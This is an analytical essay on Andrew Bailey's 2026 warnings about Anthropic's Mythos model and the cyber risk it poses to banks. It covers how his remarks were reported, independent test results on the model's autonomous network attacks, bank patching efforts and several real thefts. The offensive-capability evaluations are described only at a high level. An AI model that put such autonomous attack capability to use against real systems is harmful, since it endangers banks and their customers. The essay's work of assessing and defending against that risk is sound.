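Bailey used "may" in the Columbia remark but not in this phrase. But he was sure only that regulators faced a serious challenge. That was true even if Mythos turned out to be weaker than Anthropic claimed, because regulators would still have to find that out. His next sentence was about the speed of AI development, so he may have been thinking of the difficulty of keeping up as much as of any attack.

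The two sentences the Financial Times quoted from Bailey don't mention banks. Its report began by saying senior officials had warned that the latest models could threaten the world banking system, and Bailey was the first official it quoted, so a reader could easily take that warning as his.

The newspaper also paraphrased Bailey's view that global regulators would need to evaluate the threat rapidly. Reuters had likewise used "quickly" in a paraphrase after Columbia. Two news organisations reported the same urgency on separate occasions, so he very likely expressed it.

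It is also unclear where he was speaking. The Financial Times used "told the FT" for the head of the bank BNY, but only "said", "added" and "asked" for Bailey. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credits nearly identical quotations to The Guardian. He may have spoken to several reporters at once, or one newspaper may have taken the quotations from the other.

### How AI could lead to an attack

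Bailey told the BBC that the new AI could make it easier to detect existing vulnerabilities in core IT systems, and that criminals could then exploit them. His argument has three steps:

1. Core IT systems already contain vulnerabilities.
2. AI could make those vulnerabilities easier to detect.
3. Criminals could then exploit them.

Bailey hedged the second and third steps with "could", but he assumed the first by calling the vulnerabilities "existing". The old flaws described in Anthropic's announcement support this assumption. If the flaws are already there, a bank can start removing them without waiting to learn how good Mythos is.

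The argument is missing a step between the second and the third, because criminals must also be able to benefit from the easier detection. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, so criminals would have to use a stolen copy, use a similar model from another developer, or work from the patches that followed Mythos's findings.

Bailey also did not say what would happen to the financial system. A criminal who exploits a flaw in one bank's systems might only steal some money.

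Bailey described a smaller danger than Anthropic had, in that he spoke of AI finding flaws and criminals exploiting them. Anthropic had reported that Mythos could also build the exploits, which would make the flaws easier to exploit as well as to find. Bailey may have left this out for brevity, or because he was not yet ready to repeat the claim.

Some copies of the BBC article include the words "The consequence could be" in the quotation, which makes easier detection only a possible result of the new AI. Other copies omit those words, so Bailey seems to say outright that AI has made detection easier, and only the part about criminals remains uncertain.

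The difference affects whether Bailey had accepted Anthropic's main claim by the end of the week. The longer version of the BBC quotation is probably closer to what he said. It better fits his remarks at Columbia, where City AM quoted him asking "to what extent" the model would be able to identify vulnerabilities, and someone shortening an article is more likely to drop an opening phrase than to invent one. The shorter version would also have been defensible, given the flaws already patched.

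### When to write the rules

In the Financial Times report, Bailey asked, "What is the optimum moment to frame the rules of the road?" He said that rules written too early "risk missing the target" and may distort how the technology develops, but that if they come too late "things can get out of control". Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to steer before people understand it well, and it is hard to change by the time they do.

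Suppose that in April 2026 a government had required a licence for any AI model that could attack web browsers as well as Mythos could. Officials might well have chosen browsers because Anthropic had published clear figures for them. A developer could then have released, without a licence, a model that was mediocre at attacking browsers but excellent at attacking payments software.

Licensing could also have distorted development. A company that wanted to check its own browser for flaws would have needed a licensed model. If licences were slow to obtain or expensive, developers might have avoided security work, and defenders would have lost a useful tool. Bailey was not alone in this worry. The Financial Times reported that policymakers were reluctant to hold back a technology that could bring large economic benefits.

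The danger of waiting is that a developer could publish a comparable model for anyone to download. Even if a government banned it the next day, copies would already be on thousands of computers.

Bailey presented the two mistakes as about equally bad and did not say which he would rather make, but one is easier for a government to correct. It can amend a clumsy licensing rule, even if some companies have given up on useful projects in the meantime, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. That is a reason to risk acting too early. However, one country's rule would not stop a developer in another country from publishing such a model, so acting early might bring the burdens of regulation without preventing the harm.

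Bailey was probably talking about rules for AI developers, since early rules might distort their work. The dilemma matters much less for banks, which need to find and patch their flaws whether or not Mythos is as capable as Anthropic said. The IMF's Tobias Adrian urged authorities to be "extremely proactive" about their policy frameworks for cybersecurity, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026). Adrian was talking about defences against attack, so his advice is compatible with Bailey's caution.

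Bailey's position in April 2026 implied testing the model quickly and strengthening banks' defences immediately, while leaving open when to regulate AI itself. Quick testing would also ease the dilemma, because the sooner regulators know what a model can do, the sooner they can write a rule with a fair chance of working.

Eastern Eye's *5 things to know about Claude Mythos* reported during the meetings that British banks would get access to the model within days to look for their own weaknesses. CMORG met on 22 April and concluded that the financial sector was "prepared" for the cyber risks from new AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

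CMORG described its own members as "prepared" only fifteen days after Anthropic's announcement. British banks had been given little or no time to use Mythos by then, so CMORG can't have meant that they had fixed the flaws Mythos would find. It more likely meant that they had plans for responding to an attack and knew whom to call. Those preparations are useful, but they don't answer the question Bailey had asked at Columbia.

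### What the FSB could do

The FSB post gave Bailey a way to bring other countries' regulators into the discussion. FSB representatives discussed Mythos at a meeting on the Wednesday of that week, according to *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal on 20 April. The FSB was also gathering information from its members about the possible risks and planned to share it with regulators and central bankers, to help them judge the danger of cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself.

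Tiff Macklem, Governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks to the financial system, said the plan's aim was "that everybody is working with the right information". Some members worried that countries outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos.

Some countries and firms knew much more about the model than others. Several large American banks were already working with a test version. Britain had the results from AISI, which had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Most European regulators had not been able to test it, according to the Financial Times. Pooling information was a partial substitute for access, and the Financial Stability Board was well placed to spread it because, by its own count, it stays in touch with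 about 70 jurisdictions beyond its members through regional groups.

But the FSB's wide membership is also a weakness on cyber risk. Bloomberg reported in The Star that the FSB had "mostly taken a back seat" in this area because some members were reluctant to be open in a large group that includes countries like China. They left most of the work to smaller groups such as the G7.

Their reluctance is easy to understand. If a regulator told the group that twelve of its forty banks had not yet patched their shared payments program, other regulators could use that to warn their own banks, but a hostile government could also use it to choose targets. The problem is less acute with capital. News that a bank is short of capital can start a run, but a foreign intelligence service can't use the figure to break into the bank's computers.

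This probably limited what the FSB could collect in April. A regulator reveals little by sharing test results for Mythos or advice on defending against it, and Macklem promised only to share "the information that's available". Regulators are much less likely to tell the whole membership which of their banks are exposed. So the exercise could help members understand the model but might not show how vulnerable the global financial system was to it.

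G7 members, by contrast, can probably be franker with one another, but the group leaves out Switzerland, Singapore, India and China, whose banks may depend on some of the same software. G7 finance chiefs also met that Wednesday and discussed whether an international framework for governing AI was needed, two people told Bloomberg. One of them said there was support for exploring the idea, but the way forward was unclear. Some regulators told the Financial Times they doubted a coordinated global response was possible, given the tensions worsened by the war.

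When Bailey called Mythos a very serious challenge, the FSB had not yet decided how serious the threat was. Macklem said officials still had "work to do" to assess it against other dangers such as private credit and the energy crisis, and that there was "no immediate crisis".

### Governor or FSB chair?

Bailey wrote his letter of 13 April as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and the published copy is headed "The Chair" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). In it he sets out what the FSB will do next about private credit, life insurance and currency markets, but he does not mention Mythos.

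News reports of Bailey's comments on Mythos gave him different titles. The Financial Times and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East identified him as both Governor and chair of the FSB, while Eastern Eye called him only the Governor of the Bank of England. Readers could therefore take the same comments as the view of one central bank or as a warning from the world's financial regulators, depending on the outlet.

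The titles were accurate, but they don't show which role Bailey was speaking in. His point about evaluation by global regulators concerned the FSB's own work, so he probably made it at least partly as chair. Any bank supervisor could have said what he told the BBC about criminals. Bloomberg quoted Macklem, not Bailey, on what the FSB would do about Mythos.

The post was more useful to Bailey for bringing people into talks. City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* later reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system.

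## What did Bailey say was unknown, and what has been learned since?

Bailey left two questions open in April 2026. At Columbia he asked how far Mythos would be able to find vulnerabilities in other systems that an attacker could use. In Washington he said that he and his colleagues were having to look carefully at what the new AI "could mean for the risk of cyber crime", according to a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline. Researchers can test what a model finds, but no laboratory test can settle its effect on crime, which also depends on who gets hold of it and how well their targets defend themselves.

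Bloomberg reported in The Star that people at the Washington meetings were asking questions such as whether Mythos could lead to the mass looting of bank accounts, paralyse international payments or destroy trust in the financial system. Bailey is not on record as asking them. The closest he came was at Columbia, where he spoke of many unknowns about the threats to banking systems and other software, according to City AM's paraphrase.

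By early December 2026, there was good evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier models at attacking computers in tests, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding flaws. There was no publicly confirmed case of criminals using Mythos, or a model like it, to find a new flaw and break into a bank.

### AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in two ways and published the results in April. One test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

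These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company usually takes dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

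Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process per attempt, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably have got further. But it failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

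The tests were easier than real attacks in important ways. Mythos started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

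A large bank has staff watching its network day and night, so a model that sets off an alarm partway through an attack may be stopped before it finishes. A small supplier, such as the firm that prints the bank's statements, may have nobody watching. The results were therefore more worrying for some of a bank's suppliers than for the bank itself, at least where the supplier's network didn't give access to the bank's.

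In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos, again on undefended networks. This version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early version of Mythos from a much stronger one that members of Project Glasswing received on 7 April. The institute's first results seem to have come from the weaker version. If so, the only independent figures available when Bailey spoke understated what the model that Anthropic's partners were already using could do.

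AISI also estimated how quickly such abilities were growing. It graded hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but it is unclear by how much because the tasks had become too easy. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

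### Was Mythos "not dramatically better"?

The BBC's article, as republished by MyJoyOnline, reported that AISI's researchers had suggested Mythos was "not dramatically better" than its predecessor, Opus 4. The researchers' figures only partly support this.

The comparison with Opus 4 is odd, because the AI Security Institute named that model only in connection with its easier capture-the-flag challenges. On the simulated network, it compared Mythos with several models newer than Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 did best of those. The BBC may have meant Opus 4.6.

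On that reading, the summary is fair for single tasks, where the institute reported only "continued improvement", but hard to defend for long attacks, where it reported "significant improvement". Mythos got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average and sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did in ten attempts. An intruder who stops halfway may have stolen very little, so finishing matters more than the average suggests.

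Ten attempts per model is a small sample, though. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would go to Mythos about one time in ten by luck alone, so a cautious reader in April had some reason to wait for more evidence. The newer version of Mythos succeeded six times. By the same calculation, luck alone would give Mythos all six successes only about once in 180 times. The BBC's summary was questionable when it appeared and clearly wrong about the newer, stronger version.

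### Better at exploiting flaws

Bailey had asked about vulnerabilities "which can be exploited". In June, Epoch AI separately assessed how well Mythos found flaws and how well it exploited them, and came to a different conclusion about each.

To track exploitation, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build a working exploit. One of the harder ones gives the model descriptions of 898 real flaws and checks whether it can use each one to run its own code on the target machine. Epoch AI then drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos scored about as high as the trend would have reached seven months later.

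The seven months is an estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so even the low end puts Mythos ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of the jump for Mythos came from four groups of tests, one of which Anthropic wrote, so the figure depends a good deal on which tests the index includes.

Some people had compared Mythos with GPT-5.5 and seen no difference. According to Epoch AI, this was because some of the comparisons used the early, weaker version of Mythos, and many of the older tests had become so easy for both models that they could no longer show which was better. Larger differences appeared once researchers built harder tests.

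A lead of seven months is also short. If other developers merely kept to the trend, their best models would match the April version of Mythos by about November 2026. A rival came close sooner than that. In a letter of 9 July to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind" and gave GPT-5.5 as another example.

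### Perhaps not much better at finding them

It is harder to measure how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding flaws, because the best models had already mastered every good benchmark for this. Epoch AI instead counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending on finding flaws rose at the same time, so this is weaker evidence for Mythos than it looks. Project Glasswing came with large usage credits, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

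AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. However, recognising a flaw in a piece of code is probably much easier than finding it unprompted in a program with millions of lines.

Mythos also did poorly on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was any better at finding flaws than those tools. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that AI had become very good at finding flaws before Mythos.

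This is reasonable, but curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and perhaps no tool could have found much more in it. Bailey needed to know about software such as a bank's thirty-year-old program for calculating mortgage interest. Outsiders have probably never seen its code, and the people who wrote it may have retired. The curl result and the count from 21 organisations provide little evidence about software like that.

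Epoch AI thought the real advantage of Mythos in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This saves a lot of work. If a bank receives 500 reports and 400 are wrong, its engineers may spend months finding the 100 that matter. Mythos can often check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, so its skill at exploitation makes its reports more reliable.

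### From vulnerabilities to bank losses

Anthropic claimed to have identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026, a figure Bailey repeated in a footnote to his July letter. *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026), an interview with two security researchers at Louisiana State University, put the number of serious flaws found through Project Glasswing at more than 10,000. But a bank can't estimate its likely losses from either number.

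An attack succeeds only if the attacker can reach the flaw, the bank has not yet patched it, and the bank's other defences fail. The table uses invented numbers for two banks over one year to show how much these conditions can matter.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share that an attacker could reach | 2% | 20% |
| Reachable flaws | 20 | 10 |
| Chance that someone attacks each one before the bank patches it | 1% | 12% |
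| Expected attacks | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of attacks that get past other defences | 10% | 50% |
| Expected break-ins | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Cost of each break-in | £5 million | £5 million |
| Expected loss | £100,000 | £3 million |

Bank A has twenty times as many flaws as Bank B but one-thirtieth of the expected loss, so anyone comparing only the number of flaws would worry about the wrong bank. Bank A's expected loss is lower because it keeps most of its systems off the internet, patches within a week where Bank B takes three months, and has staff who usually notice intruders.

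If criminals got a model that could turn a published patch into an exploit overnight, the 1% in Bank A's column might become 5%. That would raise its expected loss to £500,000, even if nobody found any more flaws. This is why evidence on exploitation probably matters more to banks than evidence on discovery, and why Epoch AI thought that wide access to such models would force organisations to patch much faster.

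The researchers interviewed by LSU gave several reasons why patching faster isn't easy. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, understand old code well enough to change it safely, test the change in every setting where the program runs, and coordinate its release with other companies. Sometimes the flaw is part of the program's basic design, and no small change will remove it.

Patches can also do harm. Suppose each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping Bank A's payments for a day, at a cost of £10 million. If the bank installed all 1,000, the expected cost would be £1 million, ten times what it expected to lose to attackers before patching. Bailey made the general point in July, writing that even if nobody misused the new models, the extra patching could threaten the whole financial system because firms working faster would make more mistakes.

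Bank A could patch only the twenty flaws that attackers can reach, which would cut that cost to £20,000. But attackers can combine flaws, using one to reach another. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with access to Mythos, noted that it could join several minor flaws into a serious exploit. The table omits this danger because it treats each flaw separately.

It also leaves out shared suppliers. If forty banks like Bank A each have a 1 in 50 chance of a break-in every year, and the risks are unrelated, there will be about four break-ins every five years, usually at one bank at a time. If the only risk is a flaw in a payments program that all forty use, nothing happens in most years, but about once in fifty years all forty have a break-in on the same day. The average direct cost is £4 million a year in both cases, so a bank that looked only at its own expected loss would see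 no difference. But in the bad year the banks together lose £200 million, payments stop, and customers have no unaffected bank to turn to.

Bailey emphasized this kind of shared exposure in his letter. He also listed several limits on attackers as of July. The best models still struggled to work reliably and secretly in realistic conditions, they could be expensive to use at scale, and developers restricted access to the most powerful versions. He did not expect all of these limits to last. In November the Bank of England reported that frontier models had continued to improve, notably open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

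### What the banks fixed

Bank of America gave the clearest public account of a bank using these models for defence. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC in October that the bank had hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, on top of 3,000 people already working in that area. The work covered both the bank's own software and programs it had bought, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*.

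The cost is less clear. Moynihan told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but this included work on its anti-money-laundering controls, for which regulators had just fined it. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* opened by attributing more than $100 million to fixing bugs that Mythos had found, which goes further than what Moynihan said. The bank had also used other models, and Moynihan did not say how serious the flaws were, as Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* pointed out.

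Jamie Dimon said he thought hundreds of people at JPMorganChase were doing this work full time. Neither he nor Moynihan gave the number of flaws found, the share attackers could have reached, or the share since patched. No other bank appears to have published those figures either. The hiring shows that the models found enough flaws to occupy many people, but it doesn't show how much safer the banks became.

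Some of the most useful work happened at the banks' suppliers. In April alone, Microsoft's engineers used Mythos to find 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, a program that organisations use to store and share documents. ProPublica reported these figures from an internal presentation, in an investigation that Techdirt republished. In May, a manager told colleagues that Mythos had lived up to Anthropic's claims and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up with it. Banks that use SharePoint have to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaws.

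*FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026) reported in November that FIS, which sells software to banks, had moved to monthly security patches and was more than doubling its cybersecurity spending. The banks that use its software would then have new patches to test every month.

Moynihan expected the burden to shrink. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. Bailey, however, had told firms in July to plan for more flaws and faster patching as a lasting condition. Moynihan is right if the models are clearing a backlog of old mistakes, since a bank has to fix each of those only once. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and a better model next year may find old ones that Mythos missed. FIS's decision to issue patches every month fits Bailey's expectation better, but FIS is only one supplier.

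### Attacks on financial firms

Google provided the strongest public evidence that attackers had begun to use AI in the way Bailey described. According to LSU, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had used an AI system to find a previously unknown flaw, build a working exploit for it and prepare a large-scale attack. Google did not disclose the intended targets, so the public cannot tell whether they included a bank.

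In July, Bailey wrote that people seemed to have used the most advanced models mainly for defence so far. As Governor, he had access to confidential information from banks, so his judgment is better evidence than a newspaper's failure to find an attack. But he hedged with "would seem", and he was writing nearly six months before the end of the year.

The largest theft from a financial firm in the following months had little to do with finding flaws in software. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance, as reported in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process in September and tricked an employee into downloading a coding test that contained malicious software. They then used the employee's computer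 and one of Binance's AI tools to get into two engineers' computers, and from there reached the system that authorises transfers. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

AI played a different part in this attack from the one Bailey had worried about. The hackers got in by deceiving someone and misused a tool that the company had installed for its own staff, so patching all of the company's software might not have stopped them. The preliminary account Binance published does not mention a model that searched for unknown flaws.

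The same is true of a fraud at Fideuram, an Italian private bank, which Cybernews listed among AI-powered attacks on banks. The criminals impersonated senior executives and a lawyer to get the bank to transfer €95 million to them, so they didn't need a vulnerability in its software.

An episode in October came closer to the danger of shared software. Researchers using an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. One could let an attacker take control of the computer behind any site that had not installed the patch. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the maintainers planned to release the patch before announcing the flaws, but the news got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, whose team had shipped fixed versions ahead of time, said the team had found the same flaw independently on the night it heard something was coming.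 If a hint is now enough for a skilled team to find a flaw in one night, keeping the details secret gives banks very little time to install a patch. No public report linked the PHP flaws to a theft from a bank.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. Banks have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether a person or a model found the flaw, because the exploit can look the same either way. Criminals also have easier methods. McKim (2026), in *Just how vulnerable are we to cyberattacks?*, argued that easy targets in old software can be more worrying than sophisticated attacks. So a few AI-assisted break-ins at banks could have happened by December without the public knowing. An attack that emptied thousands of accounts or stopped a country's payments would have been much harder to hide.

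### Theft, payments and trust

The Binance theft shows that hackers can take billions of dollars from a financial firm very quickly. In four minutes they moved more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five Binance wallets, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). But the exchange controlled these wallets, and anyone who could authorise transfers from them could empty them. Looting thousands of ordinary bank accounts would take many separate payments, some of which a bank could delay or reverse. Binance froze or intercepted only about 45% of what it lost.

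By December, there was no public evidence that an AI-assisted attack had stopped a payment system. Microsoft and Google did have cloud outages that autumn. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank took these as a reminder that financial firms should not depend on a single provider of critical software. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Until it has run that test, it won't have a direct measure of how British payments would hold up.

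Bloomberg's reporters had also asked whether the danger resembled that from quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption banks use. Regulators already have a plan for the quantum threat, and current guidance calls for banks to move their most important systems to new encryption by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035. A similar timetable would not work for Mythos, because nobody can list in advance the flaws the next model will find.

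Binance is the nearest thing so far to a test of trust. The exchange halted withdrawals after the theft and began to reopen them in stages on 3 November. It later reported that hourly deposits exceeded withdrawals. It had promised to bear the losses and had already replaced 98% of the affected assets. This suggests that customers will tolerate an enormous theft if they expect to get their money back. It is less reassuring about an attack that damages a bank's records, because the bank might not know how much it owed to whom.

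## How were the remarks received?

People reacted to Bailey's remark in April 2026 without most of this evidence, and few responded to Bailey himself. News outlets often repeated his sentence about Anthropic, usually as one example of official worry, but most of the agreement and criticism concerned Mythos or the general alarm. The central banking think tank OMFIF published the fullest direct reply to what he said at Columbia, but it discussed his speech on independence and did not mention Mythos. His public disagreement with a Daily Mail contributor in July was about the Bank's own cyber defences, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*.

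### The headlines

The day before Bailey spoke, Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) had already reported cybersecurity experts' worries about banks' old computer systems. But a warning from a serving central bank governor was still news, and editors had to fit a hedged, half-joking sentence into a headline.

Reuters published Schomberg and Bruce's story under the headline *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). "Sees" suggests that Bailey had already identified the risks. The reporters were more careful in their first sentence, writing that the model "could pose" major dangers. City AM reported Bailey's warning as being that AI models could "crack" cyber systems, which kept one word of his phrase but turned a possible discovery by one company into an ability of AI models in general.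 Both outlets quoted "may have" further down but left out the joke. City AM also equated the threat with the Iran war, making Bailey's statement seem much graver than it was.

Bloomberg printed Bailey's joke about a past life but did not mention him in the headline. Its story of 16 April, which The Star also carried, was about "fear and confusion" among the global finance elite, and his remark came after several paragraphs on the mood in Washington. This context makes the joke look like a sign of fear.

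The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn went further the same day. *Mythos Sends Global Financial Elites Into Panic and Confusion* (2026) changed Bloomberg's "fear" to "panic" and moved the joke into the headline, as a question that the Governor "asks". It misquoted Bailey as speaking of a way to "unlock the entire world of cyber risks", probably because his words had been translated into Chinese and back, but it kept "may have".

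### The phrase in later months

Bailey said Anthropic "may have found a way" to "crack the whole cyber risk world ...". Writers who quoted the whole clause generally kept his hedge. Those who quoted only the vivid ending had to supply a new subject and verb, and they usually wrote that Mythos "could" do it, changing his claim.

The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) made this change within a week. It also reported that Bailey asked about vulnerabilities in "financial infrastructure", though he had said "other systems". In June, Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) used "could" again and cited the Bank of England as well as Reuters, although the remark was improvised and does not appear in the speech the Bank published. A reader who saw that citation would naturally take the remark for official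 text.

Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* used "might", which is closer to Bailey's tone. In May CeFPro Connect, a site for risk managers, quoted "may have" and said the remark described a potentially transformative moment in cyber risk, which is a fair account but omits Bailey's joke. In July GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, also kept "may have" but wrote that Bailey had "recognized" it, as though he were conceding something already established.

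The oddest change was to Reuters' headline, which was later repeated as something Bailey had said. In May, Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that he had "said he saw major cybersecurity risks" from Mythos. Those words came from the Reuters headline a month earlier, and Bailey is not on record as using them.

The shortened versions of Bailey's remark turned his guess about what a company might have done into a judgment about what its model could do. Anyone who read only those versions had some reason to think he was overstating the evidence. Still, this was not serious misquotation, since Bailey did call Mythos a very serious challenge.

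### Other officials and bankers

Several senior officials said similar things that week. Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank, spoke on the same Tuesday as Bailey. She called Anthropic a responsible company, but said that if the technology "falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". She was blunter than Bailey about regulation, telling Bloomberg that she didn't think a governance framework for such technology existed. Dan Katz, deputy head of the IMF, spoke of "immense risks from a cyber security perspective" in the report carried by The Irish Times, and wanted the subject on the international agenda for months. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, said the world could not protect the monetary system against "massive cyber risks", according to Capacity.

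John Williams, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that AI's ability to identify and possibly exploit vulnerabilities had advanced "a lot faster than many expected". At a meeting of the G30, a group of senior financial figures, Barclays chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan called Mythos "a serious issue". The Star's *Mythos a serious threat but more will follow, Barclays CEO says* (2026) reported that he expected "a Mythos 2 and a Mythos 3" to follow with "probably distressing frequency". He thought keeping up might be especially hard for large, old institutions with old systems, which include Barclays.

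Others were calmer. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said European regulators were "not starting from scratch", though he did not claim that everything was fine. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, which was already testing Mythos, said "AI is our friend". A senior executive at a European bank that had been unable to test it told the Financial Times that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, "but it is too early to know".

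The agreement among officials is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most were relying on the same few sources, chiefly Anthropic's own account and AISI's early tests, and on news of one another's meetings. Bloomberg's story in The Star reported that the apparent urgency of Bessent's meeting with bank chiefs had itself helped to put officials outside the United States on high alert.

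### Was the sector "prepared"?

On 22 April, eight days after the Columbia event, the co-chairs of CMORG said that the financial services industry "is prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". Insurance Journal named the co-chairs as UK Finance and the Bank of England, Bailey's own institution. Less than a week earlier, Bailey had called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us".

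The mixed message came from the National Cyber Security Centre as well as the Bank. The Centre also takes part in CMORG, and on the same day its chief executive, Richard Horne, was due to warn a conference in Glasgow of a "perfect storm" of AI and geopolitical conflict, according to Hinks (2026) in *UK cybersecurity chief warns of 'perfect storm'*.

CMORG did not contradict Bailey, who had not said that British banks were unprepared, and a bank can be prepared for a threat it considers serious. But Bailey had asked at Columbia how far Mythos could find flaws that attackers could use, and a bank can't know whether it is prepared without some idea of what attacks to expect. For example, a bank that can process its most important payments by hand for two days is prepared for a one-day attack but not a week-long one. By calling the industry prepared, the co-chairs implied that they knew more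 about the threat than Bailey had claimed to know eight days earlier.

The rest of CMORG's statement was more modest. CMORG said firms would "need to continue to focus on effective practices", use AI in their own defences and look into automating their response to attacks. It also pointed them to guidance from an international body that financial firms use to share information about threats, and planned to meet again in early May with more of the industry.

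"Prepared" was therefore probably meant more as reassurance than as a finding. The co-chairs could hardly have said that the banks weren't ready, because that would have frightened customers and encouraged attackers. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence of how ready the banks were.

The authorities soon sounded more concerned, and six weeks on, Bailey's April tone looked better judged than CMORG's. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA said jointly that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and at lower cost. In the text published by the FCA, they said firms "should be prepared" to fix vulnerabilities "at scale". CMORG issued its own guidance in early June. According to *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the group now saw an immediate challenge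 for firms to adapt and thought the time allowed for fixing flaws might have to shrink from weeks to days. To make that change, a bank has to decide which tests to skip and who may approve a patch at weekends.

JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon offered a way to reconcile the two. He said in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that banks were "rather well-protected", but that this "doesn't mean everything that banks rely on" is too. CMORG could be right about the banks' own preparations while a supplier's software still had many vulnerabilities.

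### "A highlight reel"

Security specialists who thought the alarm excessive rarely mentioned Bailey, but several of their arguments apply to his warnings. One was that officials were taking the word of Anthropic, the company that made the model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an April essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, compared Anthropic's evidence to "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and said that nobody outside the company had seen the rest.

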